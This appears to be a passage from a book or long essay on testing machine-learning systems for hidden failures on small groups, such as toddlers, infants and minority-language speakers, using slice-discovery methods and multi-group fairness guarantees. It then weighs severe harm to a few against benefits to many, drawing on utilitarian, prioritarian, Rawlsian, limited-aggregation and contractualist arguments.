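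Hidden stratification is avoidable, at least for groups that somebody has thought of. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested commercial software on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. They measured how well it detected ordinary collapsed lungs and the more dangerous tension type in four groups: patients with no chest drain, patients with no fractures, patients with no air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. In all eight comparisons, the group's AUC was no more than 0.05 below the overall figure, which was within the margin the researchers had set.

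The software was trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains and fractures, so it may have relied less on drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. The largest fall was for patients who were not upright, and position was the only one of the four features missing from the training labels. That fits the explanation, though collapsed lungs are also harder to see in patients who are lying down.

The lead author works for the software's maker, and the test included only 65 ordinary and 39 tension cases without a drain. The test also excluded everyone aged 16 or under, so its result is no reassurance about infants, on whom other adult-trained systems did worst.

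### How automatic slice discovery works

Since about 2020, researchers have developed programs that search for slices automatically. Most follow the same steps:

1. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar cases get similar numbers.
2. The program groups cases that have similar embeddings and on which the system made similar errors.
3. A person or a second program describes what the cases in each group have in common.
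4. Testers check on new data that the system really does worse on cases that fit the description.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a precise version of the second step. Their program, also called Domino, assumes that each case belongs to one of several slices, and that the cases in a slice share a typical embedding *z*, a typical correct answer *y* and a typical answer from the system, *ŷ*. The probability of a case is then

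Σⱼ P(slice *j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × [P(*y* | *j*) × P(*ŷ* | *j*)]^γ

The program adjusts the slices until the actual cases are as probable as possible. When γ is zero, it groups cases only by appearance. When γ is large, it groups them mainly by the kind of error, so the members of a slice may look nothing alike.

To describe a slice, Domino uses a network trained on images and their captions, so that images and phrases have comparable embeddings. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common category and looks for the phrase that best matches the difference. If the slice consists of missed pedestrians, subtracting the average for pedestrians leaves what distinguishes the missed ones, which might match "toddler" or "crouching".

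The last step matters because a program that searches many groups for errors will always find one with more than average, if only by chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore define the slices on one set of cases and score them on another. Testers can also collect fresh cases that fit the description. If the description is "toddler", they can film more toddlers, which tests the description as well as the failure rate.

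*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a good argument that the approach can work in principle. If two kinds of case were indistinguishable in a model's internal representation, the model would have to treat them alike and fail on both equally often. A difference in failure rates therefore means that the representation separates them at least partly, and a larger difference means a clearer separation. A program with few examples may still miss the dividing line.

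The program GEORGE found a group that nobody had labelled when it was run on a model that tells malignant from benign skin lesions. The model's overall AUC was 0.957. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify, and without those images the AUC was 0.922. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the remaining benign images further. In one of the new groups, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other group. The AUC for benign lesions that had needed a biopsy was 0.875, so the model was weakest on the cases that doctors also found hard.

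### How often the programs succeed

GEORGE sorts all the cases in each category into groups. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searches the embeddings only for the neighbourhood with the highest average error, subject to a minimum size. In a model that guesses gender from faces, one such neighbourhood contained mostly young children, although the search program had no information about age. In a model that judges whether product reviews are positive, another contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because its developers had trained it only on English.

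Examples like these show that a program can find a vulnerable group, but not how often it will. To measure that, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests in which a model did badly on a slice they already knew. Domino, the best program of 2022, identified 36% of the slices, while earlier programs identified at most 23%. For rare slices of everyday photographs, Domino ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases about 35% of the time.

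In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) link each case to its nearest neighbours, then choose a set of cases, called a slice, that have large errors and many links to each other. They compared their program, MCSD, with older programs on 886 public tests. The table gives the share of the ten most typical cases in each discovered slice that belonged to the known slice.

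| Program | Rare kinds of case | Misleading cue in training | Wrong labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight (2021) | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Domino (2022) | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| MCSD (2025) | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

This score makes the programs look better than they are because it ignores how much of the slice they found. But ten correct cases are enough for a person to recognise the problem, which may be all a tester needs. On images from a driving dataset, MCSD picked out pedestrians at night, for whom the detector's score was 53.8% instead of 71.4%. This agrees with the higher night-time miss rates in the comparison of children and adults, but MCSD had no labels showing which images were dark.

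*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) has the best scores so far, but it works only with models that first predict features a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then derive the answer from them. The program groups wrong answers by the features behind them. In four image collections with known weaknesses, between 78% and 100% of the ten most typical cases were correct, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. Somebody has to choose and label the features first, so the program can't give "short" as the explanation if it isn't among them.

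Real data has no known slice to recover, so researchers can only ask whether the groups a program finds are worth knowing about. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues ran a simplified version of Domino on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. It consistently found groups of X-rays on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with near 90% for most groups. The low-accuracy groups didn't correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, and splitting the patients by the information on record revealed no group with accuracy that low.

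The same study found a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer model was only 5% accurate. Of these, 721 were benign, so the model must have called nearly all of them malignant. The program that formed the groups gave heavy weight to the model's answers, so this group may just be a collection of the model's false alarms. A tester would have to look at the images to find out whether the lesions, or the patients, had anything else in common.

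Another way to find these groups is to compare many models instead of looking for clusters. The study of 1,800 chest X-ray models looked for images on which models with better average performance did worse. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis lists some of the patient groups affected, including people with diseases of the lining of the lungs.

### Asking people and language models for help

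A little human guidance can replace much of the guesswork in finding these groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ijner and colleagues (2025) use a program that picks the cases it is least sure about and asks a person whether each belongs to the group being sought, called a "slice". They tested this on online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or harmless. For several slices, the program was nearly as accurate with 2% to 10% of the available answers as with all of them. In the best result, it used 250 of 12,504 answers and sorted 85.8% of comments correctly.

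Identifying slices defined by whom a comment mentions, such as women or Christians, took only a few hundred answers. Identification of slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, barely improved with fewer than 1,000 answers in one set-up. Comments that mention the same group share vocabulary, unlike comments that provoke the same reaction. People who hint at suicide without using the word probably also form a slice without shared vocabulary. Accuracy is a weak measure for rare slices, since a program that puts nobody in a slice containing 2% of people is right 98% of the time. The person answering must already know what the slice is, so the method is better at measuring the extent of a suspected problem than at discovering one.

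A language model can suggest which groups to check. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks one to list conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores how well each object in the test images fits the condition, and the program keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. In effect, it draws a failure curve for an attribute the language model proposed. Of the ten most typical cases, 73% were correct, compared with 63% for an earlier program.

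To test it, three experienced researchers studied the errors that several models had made on about 12,000 images and described 42 patterns. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these patterns. Before the test, the researchers replaced every error outside the 42 patterns with the correct answer. This makes the scoring fair, but it also makes the task easier than in practice, where most errors belong to no pattern.

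### What happens to very small groups

The invented detector shows why the size of the test matters. With the threshold at 80 cm, a random test of 2,000 encounters produces only about one failure with a short toddler, and no program can form a group from one failure. A test of 100,000 encounters would produce about 160 failures, 63 of them with short toddlers, and a program could search those for a group.

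The programs also have minimum group sizes. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights as small as 0.1% of the data but saw no common theme in them, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. A 2% spotlight that covered exactly the toddlers would still hide the problem affecting those shorter than 80 cm, who are only 0.3% of the detector's encounters. MCSD also requires the user to choose a size in advance. In Domino's tests, the rare slices made up 1% to 10% of a category.

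CB-SLICE can form small groups, but it lowers their scores when it ranks which groups people should examine first. It multiplies each group's score by 1 − e^(−*N*/*τ*), where *N* is roughly the number of errors in the group and *τ* is a number the user chooses. A group with *τ*/10 errors keeps less than 10% of its score. This pushes meaningless clusters down the list, along with any small group of vulnerable people. A tester who cares about severity should read the bottom of the list too.

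A group's distinctiveness can matter more than its size in determining whether it is found. Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary clustering methods often missed small groups, so they made GEORGE split the data into many small clusters and then discard those that looked spurious. In a test with handwritten digits, the digit 8 made up 1.2% of its category. In 80% of runs, one cluster contained about three quarters of the 8s, and 8s made up just over half of that cluster.

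Blond men were a larger group, making up 6% of the blond faces in a collection of photographs, but GEORGE was worse at isolating them. A hair-colour model was 95.7% accurate overall and 40.3% accurate on blond men. GEORGE put 88% of the blond men into one group, but 86% of that group were other people. The model was 56.7% accurate on the worst group GEORGE found, so a tester would have known something was wrong, but would have underestimated the problem and seen mostly women in the pictures. With embeddings from a general image model instead of the hair-colour model's own, 93% of the group were blond men. The general embeddings gave worse results on the other datasets, so a careful tester would try more than one kind.

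### Guarantees that cover many groups at once

A developer can require a system to behave well for every group in a large collection, instead of searching for one group where it behaves badly. Three definitions of this requirement treat small groups very differently.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers programs that predict probabilities. A predictor is *α-calibrated* on a group if, among members who receive the same prediction *v*, the average true probability is within *α* of *v*. (The formal definition ignores a small share of the group.) A predictor is *α-multicalibrated* if it is α-calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. The collection can include any group that a simple computation on the recorded data can pick out, such as people who share a particular combination of four attributes.

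Suppose a program estimates the chance that the detector will miss each person, and gives 3.3% for every toddler. It is calibrated for toddlers as a group, because their average risk is 3.3%. But the true risk is 20% for toddlers shorter than 80 cm and 0.1% for the rest. If "shorter than 80 cm" is in the collection, the program fails multicalibration.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any predictor multicalibrated without reducing its overall accuracy. Each group must make up at least some minimum share of the population, and in the simplest version of their proof, the number of cases that suffices grows with the sixth power of one divided by that share. Lowering the minimum from 20% to 2% multiplies that number by a million. They also derive a better bound, so the real requirement is lower, but small groups still need a lot of data. Multicalibration also doesn't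 ensure that groups are treated equally, only that their predicted risks are accurate. A program satisfies it by correctly giving a short toddler a 20% risk of being missed, but the detector still misses one short toddler in five unless the vehicle slows down in response.

The second definition compares how often a system makes a given decision or error in different groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, start with a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, so it looks fair on race and on gender, yet it rejects every black woman. They therefore require, for every group in a large collection, that

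share of the population in the group × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ tolerance

Checking for badly treated groups is hard when attributes can combine freely, since 18 yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. Their proof also suggests a practical shortcut, which is to train a second model to predict from people's attributes where the audited model goes wrong. The rule the second model learns describes a badly treated group.

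Multiplying by group size gives little weight to failures in small, vulnerable groups. A failure rate 20 points above average in a group that makes up 2% of people counts as 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points, the same as a one-point gap affecting 40% of people. For toddlers shorter than 80 cm, the product is only 0.06 points. If the tolerance is one point, any group smaller than 1% passes even if the system fails every member.

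Multiplying the gap by the group's share makes sense because a large gap in a tiny group may be chance. When the rate is a failure rate, share times gap times the number of encounters is the number of extra failures in the group. That count is correct, but it treats every failure as equally bad. An auditor could also multiply by severity, which would raise the 0.4 to 2 points if a failure did five times the usual damage. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states the requirement without the group's share, so a 20-point gap counts as 20 points whoever it affects. Testers who use that version need enough cases from each group to tell a real gap from chance.

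Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021) let testers choose the smallest group to consider, as a share of the population. Their *worst-case subpopulation performance* is the worst average result in any group of at least that size that can be defined by chosen attributes. To calculate it, testers estimate the failure rate at each value of the attributes, rank the values from worst to best and average over the worst ones that together make up the chosen share. The table shows this calculation for the detector, with height as the attribute and the threshold at 80 cm.

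| Minimum share of encounters | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 6.4% |
| 0.3% | 20% |

A regulator who asked for the worst 10% would see a failure rate below 1%. The minimum group size should therefore be the size of the smallest group that needs protection, and testers have to set it before they see the results. They can find a group that nobody has labelled only if the attribute that distinguishes it has been recorded.

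### Groups that are not in the data

None of these methods can discover a group that is absent from the test data. If testers film only on weekday mornings, few school-age children appear, and clustering will not reveal a problem with them. The pedestrian study left out everyone under 50 pixels tall, so a search of its results could not have identified the smallest figures as a vulnerable group. Guarantees over many groups also cover only the population that the data represent.

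Errors in the test labels can also hide a group that is in the data. If an annotator overlooks a toddler behind a parked car, a detector that misses the child too is scored as correct. Seah and colleagues warn that their radiologists may have missed faint signs of collapsed lungs in patients lying down, which would make the software look better on those patients than it was.

To find missing groups, testers need knowledge from outside the data. *Hazard analysis*, a routine part of safety engineering, starts with what the system is supposed to do and asks how each function could go wrong, in what circumstances and for whom. A pedestrian detector is supposed to report a person in the vehicle's path, but it might report nobody, report the person too late or place them wrongly. Testers consider where and to whom each error could happen, and identify candidate groups such as toddlers between parked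 cars, wheelchair users seen from the side or workers kneeling at manholes. They then know which groups to film. Developers don't have to observe any failures first, so they can do this analysis before they build anything. Like schema completion, though, it is limited by what the participants can imagine.

For that reason, it matters who takes part in the search. Without seeing any test results, a children's radiologist could have warned the makers of adult chest software that infants have a large thymus and relatively wide hearts. The audit that exposed the chest-drain problem also depended on a radiologist knowing what a drain means.

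Carers know things that datasets rarely include, such as that a frail person often slides off a bed instead of crashing to the floor. There is some evidence that such knowledge helps. The fall detector developed with laboratory falls modelled on those of older people found a larger share of real falls than any of the six methods trained on volunteers' simulations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests used different sensors and people, and that detector's test included just ten real falls.

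Speakers of a minority language can tell a chatbot's developer which dialects and spellings people use, and how they talk about suicide when the direct word is taboo. A set of test messages translated from English would contain none of those expressions, so a chatbot could pass the test and still miss most messages from suicidal users. The developer should ask speakers before collecting test data, because their answers determine what to collect.

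Incident reports can reveal groups that nobody had thought of, though only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. They underrepresent people who can't complain, so a developer has to ask parents, nurses and helpline staff for reports, as well as users. One report is weak evidence of how often a failure happens, but it can be enough to identify a group. If a parent reports that a car failed to slow for a child on a low tricycle, testers can film fifty more tricycles, measure the failure rate and vary the rider's height to see where the failures begin.

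## Weighing severe harm to a few against benefits to many

An estimate of the harm to each group doesn't settle whether anyone should use a system. Suppose the company running the invented fleet can keep its human drivers or replace them with one of two systems, A and B. In the table, "adults" means everyone who is not a toddler. For now, assume that every injury is equally severe and that each encounter involves a different person.

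| | Adults injured a year | Toddlers injured a year | Total | Risk to each adult | Risk to each toddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.097% | 0.25% |
| System A | 500 | 150 | 650 | 0.051% | 0.75% |
| System B | 800 | 40 | 840 | 0.082% | 0.20% |

Option A causes the fewest injuries overall but triples the number of injured toddlers. Option B causes more injuries than A but is the only option that makes both groups safer than they are with human drivers.

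If toddler injuries carry a harm weight *w*, the weighted total is 500 + 150*w* for A, 800 + 40*w* for B, and 950 + 50*w* for the human drivers. B is better than A when *w* is above about 2.7, and A is worse than the drivers when *w* is above 4.5. B is better than the drivers at every weight. The company therefore needs to know whether anything justifies a weight above 2.7, or whether it should compare the injuries in some other way.

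### Adding up the injuries

A utilitarian, who wants the least total harm, chooses A because it injures 300 fewer adults than B, though 110 more toddlers. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi defended this way of choosing with a thought experiment in which you choose without knowing who you are, with an equal chance of being anyone. Your risk of injury would be 0.065% with A, 0.084% with B and 0.1% with human drivers, so A would be your safest choice.

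This argument is stronger than usual when the vulnerable group is defined by age, because every adult was once a toddler. Someone who has 2% of their lifetime encounters as a toddler and the rest as an adult has the lowest lifetime risk with A. But the argument does not apply to speakers of a minority language, who may never become fluent in a larger one. Today's adults would also get A's benefits without having faced its risks as toddlers.

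The usual objection to adding up harm across people is that nobody suffers the total. Henning (2023) describes critics who insist that moral reasoning should never appeal to the combined weight of several people's losses. If adding is always allowed, enough headaches outweigh a death. A utilitarian can answer that the adults here face serious injuries, not headaches, and that refusing ever to add also has odd results. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that we then couldn't say that preventing a million broken left legs matters more than preventing one person from breaking both legs.

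### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* starts from a choice that the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined. A parent of one healthy child and one with a painful disability can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's illustrative numbers, the healthy child's wellbeing is 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's is 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child.

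Parfit explains this judgement with the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." This extra weight depends on a person's own level of wellbeing, not on the gap between that person and others. Similarly, people at high altitude find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down.

Parfit leaves the amount of priority for the worse off to judgement. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has applied the view to public policy, uses a formula that sets the priority with a parameter, γ. A life with wellbeing *u* has the moral value *u*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln *u* when γ is 1. When γ is zero, the total moral value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. As γ increases, a loss that leaves someone badly off counts for more relative to an equal loss to someone who remains well off.

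To get a harm weight from this formula, we have to drop the assumption that all injuries are equally severe. Suppose a life is worth 80 without a serious injury, 60 with one in adulthood, and 40 with one as a toddler. The toddler loses 40 and the adult 20, so the toddler's injury is twice as severe. At γ = 2, the loss of moral value is 1/60 − 1/80, or 0.0042, for the adult and 1/40 − 1/80, or 0.0125, for the toddler, which is three times as much. Dividing this by 2 to account for severity leaves a harm weight of 1.5.

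| γ | One toddler injury counts as | Harm weight, with severity divided out | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 adult injuries | 1.0 | A |
| 1 | 2.4 adult injuries | 1.2 | A |
| 2 | 3.0 adult injuries | 1.5 | B |
| 4 | 5.1 adult injuries | 2.6 | B (A is worse than human drivers) |

The best option changes from A to B at a γ of about 1.6. The Priority View does not determine the right γ, so two people who accept it can still disagree about which system is best.

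They can also disagree about who is worse off. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. The table uses whole lives, so a healthy toddler with 80 good years ahead isn't badly off and gets extra weight only because of what the injury would do. A frail pensioner who has had a good life would get little priority by that standard but a lot if priority depended on how well off people are at the time.

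The table applies the formula to how people's lives turn out. Because each toddler faces only a risk of harm, someone could instead apply it to each person's expected wellbeing before the encounter. Even with A, a toddler's expected wellbeing is 80 − 0.0075 × 40, or 79.7, almost the same as an adult's. At γ = 2 the harm weight is then barely above 1, and the formula favours A.

Adler prefers to judge policies by how lives turn out. The main difficulty is that a prioritarian could then reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects, because it leaves a few people very badly off. The answer is that some children will spend decades with the injury, however good their prospects were, and the Priority View is concerned with the lives they actually live.

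### Protecting the worst off above all

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Unlike Harsanyi, he assumed they also wouldn't know the probability of ending up in any given place. He argued that they would then guard against the worst outcome, and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group. Economists call the general rule *maximin*, because it maximises the minimum.

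Maximin favours B for the fleet. Toddlers are the group at highest risk under every option, and their risk is lowest under B, higher with human drivers and highest under A. If we compare individuals instead of groups, strict maximin gives a tie, because the worst-off person is an injured toddler under every option. The usual tie-breaker is to choose the option that leaves the fewest people in that position, which is again B.

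Maximin gives the worst off unlimited priority. If another system prevented all 950 adult injuries but raised toddler injuries from 50 to 51, a company that followed maximin would keep the human drivers. Harsanyi objected to maximin in 1975 with the case of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. The second patient is worse off, so a doctor who followed maximin would give them the drug.

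Rawls replied that he meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale choices such as how a doctor treats patients. That weakens the case for applying it to a pedestrian detector. The case is also weaker because the company has fairly good estimates of the probabilities, and Rawls's argument depends on having none.

### When small benefits stop counting

Limited, or partial, aggregation is a middle position between adding up all competing claims and adding up none. Voorhoeve gave an influential version in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A later paper, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), illustrates it with two choices for a health service. In the first, the service can save either one young adult from death or some number of young adults from paraplegia. In the second, the alternative to preventing the death is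 saving some number of people from a day's mild headache. Voorhoeve holds that enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the death, but no number of headaches does.

Voorhoeve gives each person a claim that is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Weaker claims count only if they are close enough to the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve then adds up the claims that count, giving stronger ones more weight.

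A lesser harm is close enough to a greater one to count against it if people could decently spare themselves the lesser harm instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. Someone would be within their rights to spend their own resources on avoiding paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so a claim to avoid paraplegia counts against a claim to be saved from death. A claim to avoid a headache doesn't count, because no one would be within their rights to put avoiding a headache ahead of a stranger's life.

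Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 64% of 532 respondents gave this pair of answers. Another 31% would save the one life in both cases, as maximin requires, and only 4% accepted that enough paraplegias or enough headaches could outweigh a life. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and people interested in the topic were probably more likely to answer, so the figures don't show what the public thinks.

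Limited aggregation changes little in the fleet example. Adults' serious injuries are clearly close enough to toddlers' to count, so the choice still depends on how much stronger the toddlers' claims are. The view would make a difference if the benefit were trivial. Suppose A prevented no adult injuries and only saved each adult 30 seconds of waiting at the kerb. A utilitarian would have to weigh the total, more than 8,000 hours a year, against the 100 extra injured toddlers, while someone who accepts Voorhoeve's view would ignore the time saved.

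Mann (2026) defends a version of this view, but it has a structural problem, which Joe Horton set out in 2018. In *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart explains the problem using an example about hospital wards. In the example, four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and lost fingers count against paraplegia but not against death.

- Given a choice between one death and five lost limbs, the hospital should prevent the lost limbs.
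- Given a choice between 100 cases of paraplegia and 1,000 lost fingers, it should prevent the lost fingers, if there are enough of them to outweigh the paraplegias.
- Now merge the wards, so that the choice is between the death with the paraplegias and the limbs with the fingers. The hospital should save the first group, although both of its halves lost before. The fingers no longer count, because someone might die, and 100 paraplegias easily outweigh five limbs.

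Hart concedes that no form of limited aggregation can avoid such reversals but argues that they are tolerable. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose, because players affect one another. Likewise, the presence of a dying person changes whether a lost finger matters. This seems a fair defence of the theory, but in practice a regulator who followed it could approve two software updates separately and reject them as a bundle. A company could then get a different answer by repackaging its requests.

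Horton's (2020) *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* gives another argument, which is directly relevant to a fleet that makes a vast number of trips. It seems fine to cure someone's headache at a one-in-a-zillion risk of killing somebody else, but wrong to cure a zillion headaches if one person will certainly die. Yet making the first choice a zillion times can bring about the second result. Horton concludes that no view of this kind can be adequate.

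In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu replies that a series of choices can be wrong even if each would be right on its own. For example, you might have to bear one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, however much you had already suffered. It doesn't follow that you would have to bear decades of pain, one second at a time. If Wu is right, a company can't defend its fleet by pointing out that the risk on each trip is small. The company makes one decision covering a million encounters, so it has to justify their combined effect.

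### Nobody knows which toddler will be hurt

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, called *contractualism*, people object only on their own behalf, and we compare their complaints one at a time. But when the company chooses a system, nobody knows whom it will harm. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints *ex ante*, by the risk each person faces beforehand, or *ex post*, by the harm someone will suffer.

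Judged ex ante, a toddler's complaint against A is an added risk of 0.55 percentage points compared with B, while an adult's complaint against B is an added risk of 0.031 points compared with A. The toddler's complaint is about 18 times as strong, so the company should choose B even without a harm weight. It should also prefer human drivers to A. Although A prevents many adult injuries, that benefit is spread over 980,000 people, so each adult gains little.

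The trouble is that the number of people makes no difference. If a hundred times as many adults faced the same risks, A would prevent 30,000 more adult injuries than B, and the toddlers' complaint would still prevail. In a similar example from Francis, we can save either one named man from certain death or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so on a purely ex ante view we should save the one man.

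Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante approach, accepts that we should save the 800. He argues that complaints are only one part of morality and that we also have reasons to improve people's lives, whoever they turn out to be. But Lazar observes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that if those reasons simply add up, enough headaches again outweigh a death. Francis adds that if Frick can find a rule for those reasons that avoids this result, the rule will decide the cases by itself and the complaints will be unnecessary.

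Ex post contractualists start from the fact that some toddlers and some adults will certainly suffer injuries. If the injuries are equally severe, the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon would break such ties by the number of people on each side, which favours A. If a toddler's injury is worse, the strongest complaint comes from an injured toddler, and the company should choose B unless the adults' slightly weaker complaints can combine against it.

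This approach seems to forbid some ordinary activities that benefit everyone. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease but gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest, but at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint seems to rule it out. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualist principles either amount to adding up harms and benefits across people or would forbid nearly everything, since almost all activity puts someone at risk. Even B could fail the test, because its 40 injured toddlers may include some whom a human driver would not have hit.

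The dispute remains open. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) moved away from the earlier book and argued that we should sometimes judge risks ex ante. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should keep the ex post approach because the alternative has implications they would find very hard to accept. Francis proposes a combination in which a low probability weakens a claim but can't make it irrelevant, so small risks of serious injury still add up. For the fleet, this comes close to comparing expected totals, which favours A if all injuries are equally severe.

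When a failure threshold falls inside the group, the result of the ex ante approach depends on what the company knows. B reduces toddler injuries from 50 to 40, but suppose 30 of those 40 happen to toddlers shorter than 80 cm, who would suffer only 8 of the 50 with human drivers. For these toddlers, B raises the risk in each encounter from 0.25% to 0.95%. They have a much stronger complaint against B than anyone has against human drivers, so on the ex ante view, a company that knows this should reject B.

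But if the company has never tested by height, it can say that B lowers every toddler's risk as far as anyone knows. An acceptable ex ante view has to use the risks that the company could have discovered with a reasonable amount of testing, or it would reward the company for not looking.

### Does vulnerability itself deserve extra weight?

So far, toddlers have received extra weight only because an injury leaves them worse off or because their individual risk is higher. People also give reasons that concern vulnerability itself, such as toddlers' inability to consent to the risk. Adult pedestrians don't consent to it either, since only passengers chose the vehicle. But toddlers also can't refuse the risk, whereas an adult can avoid certain streets, complain or vote for a ban.

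A second reason is dependence. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that we owe special protection to people whose interests depend heavily on our choices. He held that a parent has duties to a child mainly because the child depends on that parent, rather than because of a promise or a blood tie. Other people on whom the child depends can acquire similar duties. A parent can hold a toddler's hand but can't know that a detector fails below 80 cm. Only the company can find that out and fix it, so by Goodin's argument the company is responsible for protecting toddlers below that height.

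Dependence explains who must act and how hard they must look for harm. It is less clear that dependence also justifies a numerical weight, such as counting a toddler's broken leg as equal to three adults' broken legs.

The third reason is that A imposes new risk on people who gain nothing from it. This is a stronger objection to A than the first two, because many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Parfit describes the common view that we shouldn't kill one person as a means of saving many from a natural threat, even though more deaths would be the worse outcome. The toddlers' injuries do nothing to protect the adults, so A doesn't use toddlers as a means, and the objection is weaker than in Parfit's case. The objection still has some force, but Voorhoeve's theory doesn't capture it, because the theory deals only with relieving harms that arise naturally.

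People who accept this objection may treat it as a limit instead of a weight. They would rule out any system that makes a vulnerable group less safe than before, then choose the remaining option with the lowest total, which is B. But this limit would also rule out a system that prevented 900 adult injuries and caused one extra toddler injury.

All three reasons can lead to double counting. Suppose the company counts each toddler injury as two adult injuries because toddlers live with their injuries for longer, and the comparison correctly favours A. Adding a harm weight of 1.5 "because toddlers have their whole lives ahead of them" would count those extra years twice. Each toddler injury would then count as three adult injuries, and the comparison would wrongly favour B.

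The table counts injuries, not missed detections, so its figures also already reflect the fact that toddlers can't jump out of the way. To check a proposed weight for vulnerability, the company can imagine a toddler and an adult who lose the same amount and end up equally badly off. A reason belongs in the weight only if it still seems to favour the toddler. Dependence might pass this test, but physical fragility doesn't.

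### Life-years and fair innings

The company must also choose a unit of harm. If it counts lost years of life instead of injuries, a fatal injury to a toddler counts for more than one to an 85-year-old. The table shows the life-years lost if every injury were fatal. In the last row, the 20,000 encounters are with people in their eighties instead of toddlers.

| Average years of life left | Human drivers | System A | System B |
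|---|---|---|---|
| Adults 40, toddlers 80 | 42,000 | 32,000 | 35,200 |
| Adults 12, toddlers 80 | 15,400 | 18,000 | 12,800 |
| Adults 40, people in their eighties 8 | 38,400 | 21,200 | 32,320 |

When the adults are of average age, a toddler's death counts for twice as many life-years as an adult's, and A is still the best option. In a retirement town, where the adults have 12 years left to live, A becomes the worst option. A does best when the small group is old. It kills 100 more people in their eighties than human drivers do, but those deaths lose only 800 life-years, while A saves 18,000 among other adults.

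Health economists usually discount future years, which shrinks the toddlers' advantage. At 3.5% a year, the rate generally used in English health appraisals, 80 years are worth only about 1.25 times as much as 40.

The *fair innings* argument gives a different reason to favour the young, which is that everyone deserves a chance at a normal span of life and someone who has already had one has less claim to more. The philosopher John Harris discussed a version with a span of about 70 years in *The Value of Life* (1985). In that version, people below that age have equal claims, so a toddler counts for no more than a 40-year-old. In 1997 the economist Alan Williams proposed a graded version, in which health gains count for more the further someone falls short of a fair lifetime total of healthy years. A toddler would then count for more than a 40-year-old, and a 40-year-old for more than someone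 of 85.

Harris also gave one of the best-known replies to the fair innings argument, which is that people who want to go on living all value the rest of their lives equally, and none of them knows how long that will be. Other critics object that the argument discriminates by age and that a 75-year-old who spent decades in poor health may never have had fair innings. Williams's version partly answers this last objection because it counts healthy years.

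Life-years measure the time a person has left, and fair innings the time a person has already lived, so using both is not automatically double counting. But the two are so closely correlated that an analyst who applies both should justify each separately. Together they give little weight to harm to older people. For example, a fall detector that misses frail users would look like a small problem by both measures, although these users depend on it most.

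### The weights England uses

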